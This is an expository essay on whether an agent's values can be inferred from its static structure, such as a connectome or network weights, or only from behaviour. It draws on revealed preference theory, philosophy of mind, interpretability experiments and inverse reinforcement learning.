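# Can an agent's values be read from its structure, or only from its behaviour?

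## Values, fixed structure and behaviour: the terms of the comparison

An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a fruit fly or a chess program. Its values are the lasting dispositions or internal states that make it favour some outcomes over others across many situations. People have always judged one another's values by watching and listening. Structure is now another possible source of evidence, because biologists can map the complete wiring of a small brain, and anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can inspect every number in it. If an agent's values depend on its structure, a good enough record of that structure might let us identify them before the agent has done anything.

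Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes a person's values as desirable goals that motivate action, extend beyond any particular act or setting, and are ranked by importance. His list of ten includes power, security and benevolence. Because values are general, a single act may not be enough to identify them. Someone who hands in a lost wallet may care about honesty or may have noticed a camera, and only their conduct in other settings can show which. Most choices also bear on several values at once, so a single choice shows which value took priority on that occasion but little about how much more important it was.

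A goal is a value aimed at one definite outcome, such as winning this game of chess or keeping this room at 20 degrees. Schwartz ties values to feeling, which works for people but would make it doubtful from the start whether a machine could have any. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) avoids this problem by using a looser notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, whether or not it has a mind. Philosophers also disagree over whether a value is the disposition itself or an inner state that produces it, and the definition above allows either view.

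### Brains and artificial networks in outline

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends signals through a branch called an axon. A synapse is the contact at which one neuron acts on the next. A connectome is the complete map of these contacts (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*), and in practice it usually also gives the number or size of the synapses between each pair of neurons. The brain of a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). To make a connectome, technicians preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section with an electron microscope and trace the neurons from one image to the next (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). Because the animal is dead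 before its wiring is recorded, any comparison between its wiring and its behaviour has to rely on observations from before its death, or on other animals of the same species.

An artificial neural network consists of units that do simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1 from two other units, through connections with weights of 0.5 and −3. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−3) = −2, then applies a fixed rule, such as changing negative results to 0. The final 0 is the unit's activation, which is calculated anew for each input. The weights set how strongly one unit acts on another, and Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* explains that training continually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) notes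 that current models, unlike people, take in new information only during training. The network's architecture is the plan of which units feed into which and what fixed rules they apply.

Chalmers distinguishes standing attitudes from currently active ones, in both brains and artificial networks. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although the brain is not using the belief. In an artificial network, Chalmers suggests, standing attitudes would lie in the weights and active ones in the activations. Since a value is by definition lasting, the weights are the natural place to look for it. Borrowed goals are an exception. A task that a user types into a chatbot enters as input, so inspecting the weights beforehand will not reveal it.

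### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about an agent's values can come from four sources. Static structure is everything an observer can record while the agent is not running. Activity is its changing internal state while it runs. Behaviour is what it does, and a report is what it says about itself.

| Source | In an animal or a person | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Static structure | neurons, synapses, the connectome | weights, architecture, source code |
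| Activity | the firing of neurons | activations on a given input |
| Behaviour | foods chosen, money spent, places avoided | moves in a game, actions on a computer |
| Report | answers in an interview or survey | answers to questions about its own preferences |

Reports have a separate row, even though speaking is a kind of behaviour, because a report's content can be false. Economists similarly distinguish a revealed preference, which they infer from choices that have consequences for the chooser, from a stated preference, which the chooser reports or gives in answer to a hypothetical question. A false report need not be a lie, since an honest person may not know their own values. Schwartz holds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, and do so mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. For machines, the computer scientist John McCarthy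 (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed counting a program's assertions among its beliefs unless one also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. This rule is sensible, but it makes a report useful as evidence only together with an assumption about honesty, which must be supported by other evidence.

Structure and activity are easy to group together because both lie inside the agent. Chalmers, for example, contrasts behavioural interpretability, the study of a system's inputs and outputs, with mechanistic interpretability, the study of its internal mechanisms, which covers both weights and activations. The distinction between structure and activity matters in practice because someone must choose an input before they can observe an activation. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that methods that depend on a chosen set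 of inputs can miss behaviour triggered only by a rare combination of circumstances, and that the weights, which are the same whatever the input, might in principle reveal it.

Each of the four sources needs a decoder, a rule that turns a measurement of structure or activity into a statement about what the agent favours, because none of them is itself a value. Finding the right topic inside an agent is not enough to show what it favours. In Chalmers's example, a system's concepts for killing and for humans are both active, which is equally consistent with an injunction to kill humans and an injunction not to. Even a whole proposition might be something the system aims at, expects, or merely supposes for the sake of argument.

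### Reading a structure and running it

We can use a complete record of an agent to find its values in two ways. We can read the record, as a mechanic might tell from inspecting a gearbox which way a shaft will turn. Or we can run it, which means building a working copy of the agent, putting the copy into situations and watching what it does.

McCarthy described the second use for the case of a program whose complete listing is available. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and one can find out by simulating the program and its environment together, without any concept of belief or goal. But the simulation produces only behaviour. If a laboratory copies a network's weights and puts the copy through a thousand moral dilemmas, it still has to infer values from the copy's choices, and that inference is as unsettled as it would be if a stranger had made them. Running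 a copy has advantages over ordinary observation, since the experimenter can restart it from exactly the same state and change one detail at a time, but the evidence is still behavioural rather than structural.

McCarthy gave reasons for wanting more than simulation even when simulation is possible. The simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the simulator may not know the initial state of the environment. Some statements about a program also cover infinitely many cases, so no finite number of runs could establish them. "It will not sell at any price" is one such statement, and claims about values often cover infinitely many cases too.

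Atkinson's work is a small-scale example of reading from structure. Atkinson took an image-recognition network, reset about a third of its 1.2 million weights and retrained it to pick out one kind of object from a thousand, then repeated this 60,000 times with different objects. A second network, the decoder, received only the retrained weights, as lists of numbers, and had to name the object. It was right 71% of the time on networks it had not seen before, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A control experiment shows why a decoder's results need checking. Atkinson shuffled the units of a layer without moving their connections to match, which wrecks what the network does but leaves many statistical properties of its weights intact. The decoder did worse on these networks but still far better than chance, so part of its success came from traces that training leaves in the weights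 rather than from what the weights make the network do.

### The test of success

An inferred value counts as correct to the extent that it predicts the agent's choices in situations nobody has yet observed. Fitting the recorded choices is too easy a test, since a list of those choices fits them perfectly. The aim is to know the agent's policy, the complete rule for what it would do in every situation, but an observer sees only a small part of it.

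Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. Jain and Lichtman similarly argue that understanding a neural circuit should mean being able to simulate its activity and to predict what would change if someone silenced particular neurons or cut particular connections.

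Prediction alone is not a sufficient test of a claim about values, because a perfect simulation could predict everything an agent does without identifying any of its values. One of McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs and goals is economy. If two ascriptions explain the same behaviour, the one that ascribes less is better, and a stone is ascribed no beliefs or goals because it does nothing that needs explaining. A claim about values should likewise be much shorter than the list of choices it predicts.

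### A thermostat with a faulty sensor

McCarthy used the thermostat to show what ascribing a goal involves, because we can understand a thermostat without ascribing a goal to it. A faulty thermostat also shows how evidence from structure and evidence from behaviour can each mislead.

Suppose the heater comes on whenever the sensor's reading is below the number on the dial. The dial is set to 20, and the sensor reads 3 degrees too high. The heater then comes on when the true temperature falls below 17, so in winter the device holds the room at about 17, which is its effective set point.

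An inspector who reads only the thermostat's dial will take the threshold to be 20 degrees and wrongly expect heat at 18. The sensor reads 3 degrees too high, and this error is also part of the structure, so an inspector could work out that the true threshold is 20 − 3 = 17. But finding the error by inspection requires knowing what a sensor of that make should read at a given temperature, which is a fact about how the sensor relates to the world outside it.

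An observer who watches the thermostat in a house that never falls below 22 degrees will never see the heater start. This is consistent with an effective set point of 17, or of any other number below 22. The set point is underdetermined, meaning that several incompatible hypotheses fit all the available data equally well. Another year of the same data would not help, but a cold night would, because the observer would see the heater start when the room cooled to 17 degrees.

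The internal signal alone is not enough either. When the room is at 22 degrees, the sensor's signal stands at 25 and the line to the heater is off. An ordinary thermometer on the wall shows that the sensor reads 3 degrees too high. Subtracting that error from the dial setting gives 17 degrees, the temperature at which the heater would come on, although it has never done so in this house. No single source could have given that answer under the same conditions.

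Finally, the device has a display that shows "19". This is a report, and it is wrong about both the dial and the room. Correcting it requires checking it against another source and learning what drives it. The display might always show one less than the dial, or it might be stuck at 19. Turning the dial to 25 would distinguish the two, because the display would then show 24 in the first case and 19 in the second.

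It is still unclear whether the thermostat aims at 17, or aims at 20 but misjudges the temperature, because both descriptions predict the same heating at every temperature. McCarthy remarked that to allow for thermometer errors, we must ascribe to the thermostat a belief about the temperature as well as a goal, and that beliefs and goals may have to be defined jointly. If an electrician fits an accurate sensor, the room settles at 20, as the second description predicts, while the first gives no reason for any change. So as a test covers a wider range of situations, a successful description has to get more of the agent's internal structure right.

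### What the weights fix and a connectome leaves open

An artificial network's weights, architecture and input together determine its output, including any errors. Having all three is like having a thermostat's dial setting, sensor fault and wiring diagram on one sheet of paper.

In practice, the same weights don't always produce the same answer. Most language models choose each word partly at random, and even without that randomness, answers can vary between machines. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with the randomness switched off, under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of prompts processed together. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied across the twelve with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision,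 so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer can then change too. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the computation at higher precision, the variation almost disappeared. The variation that the weights leave open is therefore small, and it comes from how the network is run.

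A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, records much less than the weights of an artificial network. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares it to knowing only which weights are not zero, without knowing whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Counting synapses does not supply this information. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) notes that the counts do not translate directly into working strengths, and that the map omits much else that drives a brain, such as its chemical state at the time. Researchers who have only the wiring must guess the rest, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

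Having all of a network's weights doesn't guarantee understanding them. Voss and colleagues compare the task to working out what a program does from its compiled machine code, where every instruction is visible but it is hard to know what the quantities stand for. Still, the weights contain the information, so if someone tries to read a built-in goal from them and gets it wrong, the error lies in the decoding. The same failure with a connectome may come from the decoding or from data that never contained the answer.

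## Philosophical arguments over where an agent's values lie

Searching a connectome or a set of weights for values makes sense only if structure can reveal them. Some economists deny that it can, because they define a preference as a pattern in choices. Different philosophers have argued instead that values lie in the interpretation that makes best sense of an agent, in its internal workings, or partly in its surroundings.

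### Preferences as patterns of choice

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by supposing that each buyer ranks goods from most to least preferred. They represented this ranking with a numerical score called utility, which nobody could observe. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and tried to derive the theory's predictions from choices alone. Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) recounts how later economists completed the derivation by adding a further consistency condition, and learned to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

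The method also became a definition of preference. On this view, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means only that they would choose tea in some circumstances where coffee is available, and there is no inner preference behind the choices that a brain scan could find.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, turned this view against neuroeconomics, the attempt to explain economic choices with the help of brain measurements. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break their position into three claims:

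1. Choices are the only evidence that should test an economic theory.
2. The content of a theory consists entirely in what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
3. An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity.

If statements about preferences are only about choices, and only choices count as evidence for them, a brain scan can neither support nor refute them. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides that Pesendorfer helped prepare, uses risk aversion as an example. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, whose 2005 essay on neuroeconomics was the main target, traced much risk-averse behaviour to fear and to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. When economists call someone risk-averse, they mean that the person's utility function is concave. Each extra dollar adds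 less utility than the one before, so the person prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Calling someone risk-averse in this sense assumes nothing about the amygdala, so discoveries about it can't contradict the claim.

This is hard to dispute, and an Econlib post (2006) that otherwise criticises the essay grants that a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Gul and Pesendorfer do not reject psychology altogether. They accept that research on the mind and brain may be useful to economists, for example as inspiration for new models (Noahpinion, 2015).

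But a definition settles only how economists will use a word. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that nobody can debate a definition, and asks whether brain data would improve predictions of choice. Economists have about a dozen theories of ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown, and all of them explain the basic findings. Neural evidence might rule some of them out. It might also help forecast demand for a product unlike anything sold before, where past choices are a poor guide.

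Camerer's best example is an experiment he ran with Ming Hsu and others. They estimated each volunteer's ambiguity aversion from choices for money and found that people with less of it had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. They extended this trend to zero activity, which gave a predicted value of 0.85 for patients with damage to that region. The patients' choices later gave 0.82. So brain data predicted choices that nobody had yet observed, but only after the researchers had used other people's choices to fit the relation between activity and aversion. The prediction also relied on activity and missing tissue, so it doesn't show that such a number could be derived from the wiring of a healthy brain.

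Dietrich and List object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories concern the people who used them. Likewise, even if economists could observe only choices, their theories might still describe states of mind. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) goes further and argues that standard economics already has content that no procedure for eliciting choices could reveal.

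In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest who takes the larger apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple at a dinner party, and takes the medium one. When the large apple is no longer there, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences over both apples and company. Dietrich and List point out that these explanations can all fit every choice at the table, yet lead us to expect different choices elsewhere or different answers if we ask the guest for reasons.

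A defender of the definition can answer that a preference is the whole pattern of a person's choices, including those made elsewhere and those not yet made. This answer saves the definition but undermines the claim that only choices are evidence of preferences, because the wiring that produces a person's choices could be evidence about the ones they have not yet made.

Beliefs also make it hard to define preferences by behaviour. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later food choices badly. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman conclude that choices reveal preferences only when we also know what the chooser believes, so preferences and choices cannot be identical. Thoma, who defends the behavioural definition, replies that economists should describe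 the options as the chooser sees them, including any perceived feature that would change the choice. Beck answers that these are the features the chooser cares about, so the definition still relies on preferences. Thoma has a fair defence, since an observer might find these features by varying them and watching what happens. But the observer would still need to know what Sam thought the green paste was, which a record of what Sam ate does not include.

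Beck's other main objection is that defining preferences as choices stops them from being causes of choices. Economists often say that people choose something because they prefer it, but if the preference is the choice, this means only that they choose it because they choose it.

Dietrich and List conclude that preferences are real inner states, but they don't think economists should therefore study neurons. In their example, a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. Someone could try to explain this by tracing the signals from the cat's nose to its muscles, or by supposing that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the smell of food then comes from the living room, the second explanation needs one change of belief to predict where the cat will go, whereas revising the neural explanation would take an unmanageable amount of information. Dietrich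 and List favour functionalism, the view that a state is a preference because of the role it plays in the agent, not because of what it is made of. On this view, brain data can help to decide between rival accounts of that role, but a list of neural events can't replace such an account.

### Values as the best interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) asked how the physical facts about a person, whom he called Karl, determine what Karl believes and wants. These include facts about Karl's brain and history. On his account, Karl's desires are those in the interpretation that best satisfies a set of general principles. The beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be reasonable for someone with his life to have. Other principles connect his attitudes with what he says.

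Structure is therefore admissible evidence for Lewis, but it does not identify a desire by itself. The principles serve as the decoder.

One objection is that several interpretations might fit equally well. Lewis replied that a proof of this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles of interpretation. In the later *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that fitting a person's behaviour leaves far too many interpretations open. For example, Karl might want a long life, or he might want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. If Karl knows that he was born on a Tuesday, both desires would lead him to act in the same way. Lewis therefore proposed that we presume a person has the more natural desire.

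The presumption is sensible for people, because we have good independent reasons to think that other people's desires resemble our own. But with an unfamiliar animal or machine, we may be trying to find out whether its desires are the kind we would find natural.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and assuming it will act accordingly. He held that any system this method reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He expected such a system to need elaborate internal machinery, but many different mechanisms could produce the predicted behaviour.

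Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that on Dennett's account several interpretations can be equally valid, so long as each predicts successfully in its own context. Dennett accepted that no deeper fact would then decide between them. If two ascriptions predict the same choices in every possible situation, relying on either would mislead nobody in practice. But if they have only agreed so far, they may later predict different choices, and then one of them will be wrong.

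### The same behaviour from different insides

Ned Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a machine could behave like a thinker without being one, so having a mind takes more than behaviour that can be predicted by assuming one. He imagined a machine whose programmers have written down and stored every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person does, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

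Block's machine would also seem to have values. It might say it would rather rescue a dog than a painting from a fire, and give similar answers in a thousand other conversations. But each answer is stored as a separate entry, so a technician could change one without changing the rest. When a person stops caring about dogs, many of their answers change together because they have a common source. The machine has values if a value is a disposition, but not if a value is an inner state that produces the disposition. In the second case, only inspecting the machine's insides would show that it has no values.

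A common objection is that nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation has 30 remarks, and 1,000 sensible remarks are possible at each point, there are 1,000^30, or 10^90, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. Both points can be right. Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that behaviour is all there is to a mind. But because a machine that size is impossible to build, flexible behaviour across many situations is still good evidence that some process inside the agent generates it, though the behaviour doesn't show what that process is.

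In a thought experiment from an online forum, an agent has two desires, X and Y, and sits inside a dumb mechanism that lets through only actions that serve X. The combined system's behaviour will never reveal Y, but someone who examined the inner agent's structure could find it. The proposer suggests that people are similar, since they have filters that stop them from acting on some desires or even talking about them.

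A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that inspection could reveal Y unless the inspector also worked out what would happen in other circumstances. This seems right, but it is no objection to using structure. Y is a desire, and not just idle wiring, because it would guide action if the block were gone. The block may fail when a person gets drunk and loses their inhibitions, or when an engineer removes a software filter. An inspector who has found Y can predict what would happen next, while an observer with only a complete record of past behaviour would be surprised. If no possible change would let Y influence anything, it's hard to see why anyone should call it a desire.

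The example also relies on the assumption that Y is there. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who explain people's inconsistent choices as errors that hide an inner rational agent with stable preferences. A cut-off desire is possible, but an inconsistent choice is weak evidence of one, because the person may have no settled preference.

### Content that depends on surroundings

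Suppose that an inspector has found a state inside an agent which plays the part of a desire. The inspector still has to say what it is a desire for. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, argued that the inside of the head may not determine this. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have been alike in every detail. But the first man's word "water" referred to water and his double's word referred to the other liquid. (Human bodies contain water, so the two could not match exactly, but nothing important hangs on this.)

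Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the Mental*, extended Putnam's argument from the meanings of words to attitudes. In his example, a patient believes many true things about arthritis but also believes he has it in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well. There the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word, and the thought he expresses with it, concern a broader kind of ailment. If Burge is right, two people can be alike inside and still differ in what they believe, and presumably in what they want relief from.

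A perfect scan would show no difference between the two patients, so on Burge's view it would not show what either of them wants without added facts about their communities. The thermostat's faulty sensor was a simpler example of this problem.

Jerry Fodor and others replied that psychology can use a narrower kind of content, which the doubles share. Each man reaches for a glass when thirsty, and what the two have in common explains why. This reply is strong for predicting what an agent will do next, since each man would drink the other planet's liquid with satisfaction if someone secretly swapped them. It is weaker for judging whether an agent has got what it wanted, because that depends on which liquid it was after.

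The Twin Earth argument doesn't favour behaviour over structure, because the doubles also move in the same way and make the same sounds. An observer with a brain scan or a film of their behaviour would still have to examine the liquid in their rivers to tell them apart.

Rajcic and Søgaard give a more everyday case, in which a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that an agent's insides need not encode its whole goal. However, an experimenter could offer the mouse white cheese and yellow plastic and see which it approaches. That test would settle what the mouse follows, but it would leave open whether we should call cheese its goal because its training rewarded cheese. Putnam's doubles, by contrast, would behave alike in any test that gave both men the same liquid.

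### Many attitudes in one set of weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990) raised a difficulty about structure in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that common sense treats beliefs and desires as separate items with separate effects. Suppose Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant, and could do either at her office. Each desire would be enough to make her go, but we still think it makes sense to ask which one actually did.

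They then trained a small artificial network to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four middle units and one output unit, joined by 68 connections. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could find no part that stored the added sentence. Each weight helped to store many sentences, so they argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence caused a given output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs or desires of the kind that common sense describes.

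One reply is that the separate items may be found in the activations, where patterns for related sentences may fall into recognisable groups. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this reply, and objected that a pattern of activity disappears within moments, while beliefs last for years. Values last for years too. Dennett replied that the common-sense idea of belief never required separate items in the head, because a belief or desire belongs to the whole person and we ascribe it based on what they do. On this view, the argument doesn't show that beliefs and desires don't exist, but we can't expect to point to a particular value in the weights.

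Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) disputed the inference that representations stored together must act together. As a counterexample, they presented a network in which the same connections encode several representations, but one can still be causally active without the others. Similarly, a radio can play one station while others broadcast through the same air. If Forster and Saidel are right, a value could be spread over millions of weights and still have effects of its own.

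Later work on larger networks supports the critics up to a point. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on moves from the board game Othello, found a record of the board in its activations, and changed the moves it predicted by altering that record. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the weights of one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These results count against the view that nothing in a trained network can be singled out and changed. They don't show that each fact is stored in its own place, since a small edit can override information that is also stored elsewhere. They also concern what a network represents as true, not what it favours.

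### Goals and the models that measure them

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that an agent's goals can be measured objectively from either its structure or its behaviour. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a behavioural measure that scores how well we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it is trying to maximise some quantity. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores zero for pursuing cheese, and one that always takes the best step towards the cheese gets the highest score.

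In a maze without cheese, all routes are equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one that is just wandering. The measure gives a score of zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard observe that zero is also the highest score possible in this maze, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Another proposal, to measure first what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability, would help with some of these cases.

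Specifying the goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. If we write a goal as a list of conditions, adding one more condition gives a different goal, and the same behaviour will often fit both. The problem gets harder still when two mice compete, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

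Identifying goals from a system's internals still requires a definition of a goal. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems from their activations. Their examples were systems trained with either sparse or frequent feedback, and they counted those trained with sparse feedback as goal-directed. Their choice of examples therefore depended on an assumption about what a goal is.

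Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. A network's weights determine how it sorts any example. Unless a single rule happened to solve both tasks, running the networks on a few examples from each task would have told them apart, so the weights contained the information and the classifier failed to extract it. Atkinson's decoder had at least partial success with raw weights, so raw weights can sometimes reveal a network's task.

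Rajcic and Søgaard are still right about the more general point that both kinds of measurement need someone to decide in advance what a goal is and which goals are candidates. This doesn't make the results arbitrary. If the candidates are "cheese" and "anything yellow", a test with a piece of yellow plastic can show that one of them is wrong, whoever drew up the list. But no test can identify a goal that nobody thought to include. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may be useful within suitable limits, but they would rather place agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. An observer would still have to say what goal the agent was persisting towards.

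## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

Samuelson hoped to build the theory of demand on choices alone. Later mathematicians and computer scientists worked out how much an observer could learn from choices, even with unlimited data. To prove their results, they had to state every assumption about the agent, and most of what an observer can infer depends on those assumptions.

### What a shopper's purchases can show

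Suppose an economist knows the prices a shopper faced and the basket of goods they bought each week. If another basket would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket. If the other basket would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought that basket and something extra. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

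In week 1 an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, and in week 2 the prices are swapped. Ben buys 2 apples and 4 loaves in week 1, then 4 apples and 2 loaves in week 2. He spends $10 each time, although the other week's basket would have cost him $8. He violates GARP because his choices reveal that he prefers the loaf-heavy basket in week 1 and the other basket in week 2. Ana buys 8 apples and 1 loaf in week 1, then 1 apple and 8 loaves in week 2. She also spends $10 each time, but the other week's basket would have cost her $17. Her choices don't reveal how she ranks the two baskets, so they are consistent with GARP.

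In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good explains them all, meaning that each basket has the highest utility the shopper could afford. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the theorem needs some assumption like this, which ensures that the shopper could always be made better off. Without it, a constant utility function would explain any purchases, including Ben's, because a shopper who is indifferent to everything might buy anything.

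Afriat's theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but there may be many. If a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves, Ana's purchases fit a utility equal to the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, which gives both her baskets a score of 10. They also fit the smaller of a + 2b + 5 and 2a + b, which gives the apple-heavy basket 15 and the loaf-heavy one 10. Adding the 5 to 2a + b instead reverses the ranking. So we can't tell from Ana's consistent purchases which basket she would take if a friend offered her either one free.

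### Rewards that fit a policy

Unlike a shopper's single choice, most behaviour consists of actions that affect which choices come next. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each state of the world, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows how the environment responds to each action watches the agent's policy and calculates which rewards the agent could be maximising.

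The agent's policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it takes leads to at least as much future reward as any other action would. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward in each state, P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. For the inequality to hold, the agent's actions must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that other actions would lead to.

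Setting every reward to zero makes the left side zero, which satisfies the inequality whatever the agent did. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so zero is always a possible answer. More data from the same agent cannot rule it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

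Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit the observed policy, one that makes that policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This avoids the zero reward, but the agent's behaviour provides no evidence that its true reward has this property.

### Changing the agent's surroundings

Amin and Singh distinguish two causes of the ambiguity. The first is that some rewards differ only in their units or zero point. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the two sets can be treated as the same. The second is that some rewards differ in substance, but the agent has never faced a situation in which they would lead it to act differently.

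In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the journey. Both explanations fit every move in this maze. The experimenter then rebuilds the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent settles at y, then y must be rewarding, and the experimenter can use the distances to estimate roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

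Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's rewards. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state is at least as rewarding as the other, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose whether to stay there or take a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent accepts the gamble only when the chance of the best state is above 70%, its current state has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states, about ten rounds find the best state, ten more find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles measure the rewards of all the others to within 0.01.

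Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even their best estimates had an average maximum error of more than 5, half the value of the best square. Amin and Singh also prove that when the set of environments is limited, always choosing the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining rewards takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. But if no available environment separates two rewards, the experimenter can't tell them apart.

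All these results assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment and has the same reward in all of them. A mouse on its first day in a new maze does not act optimally, because it doesn't yet know where the walls are.
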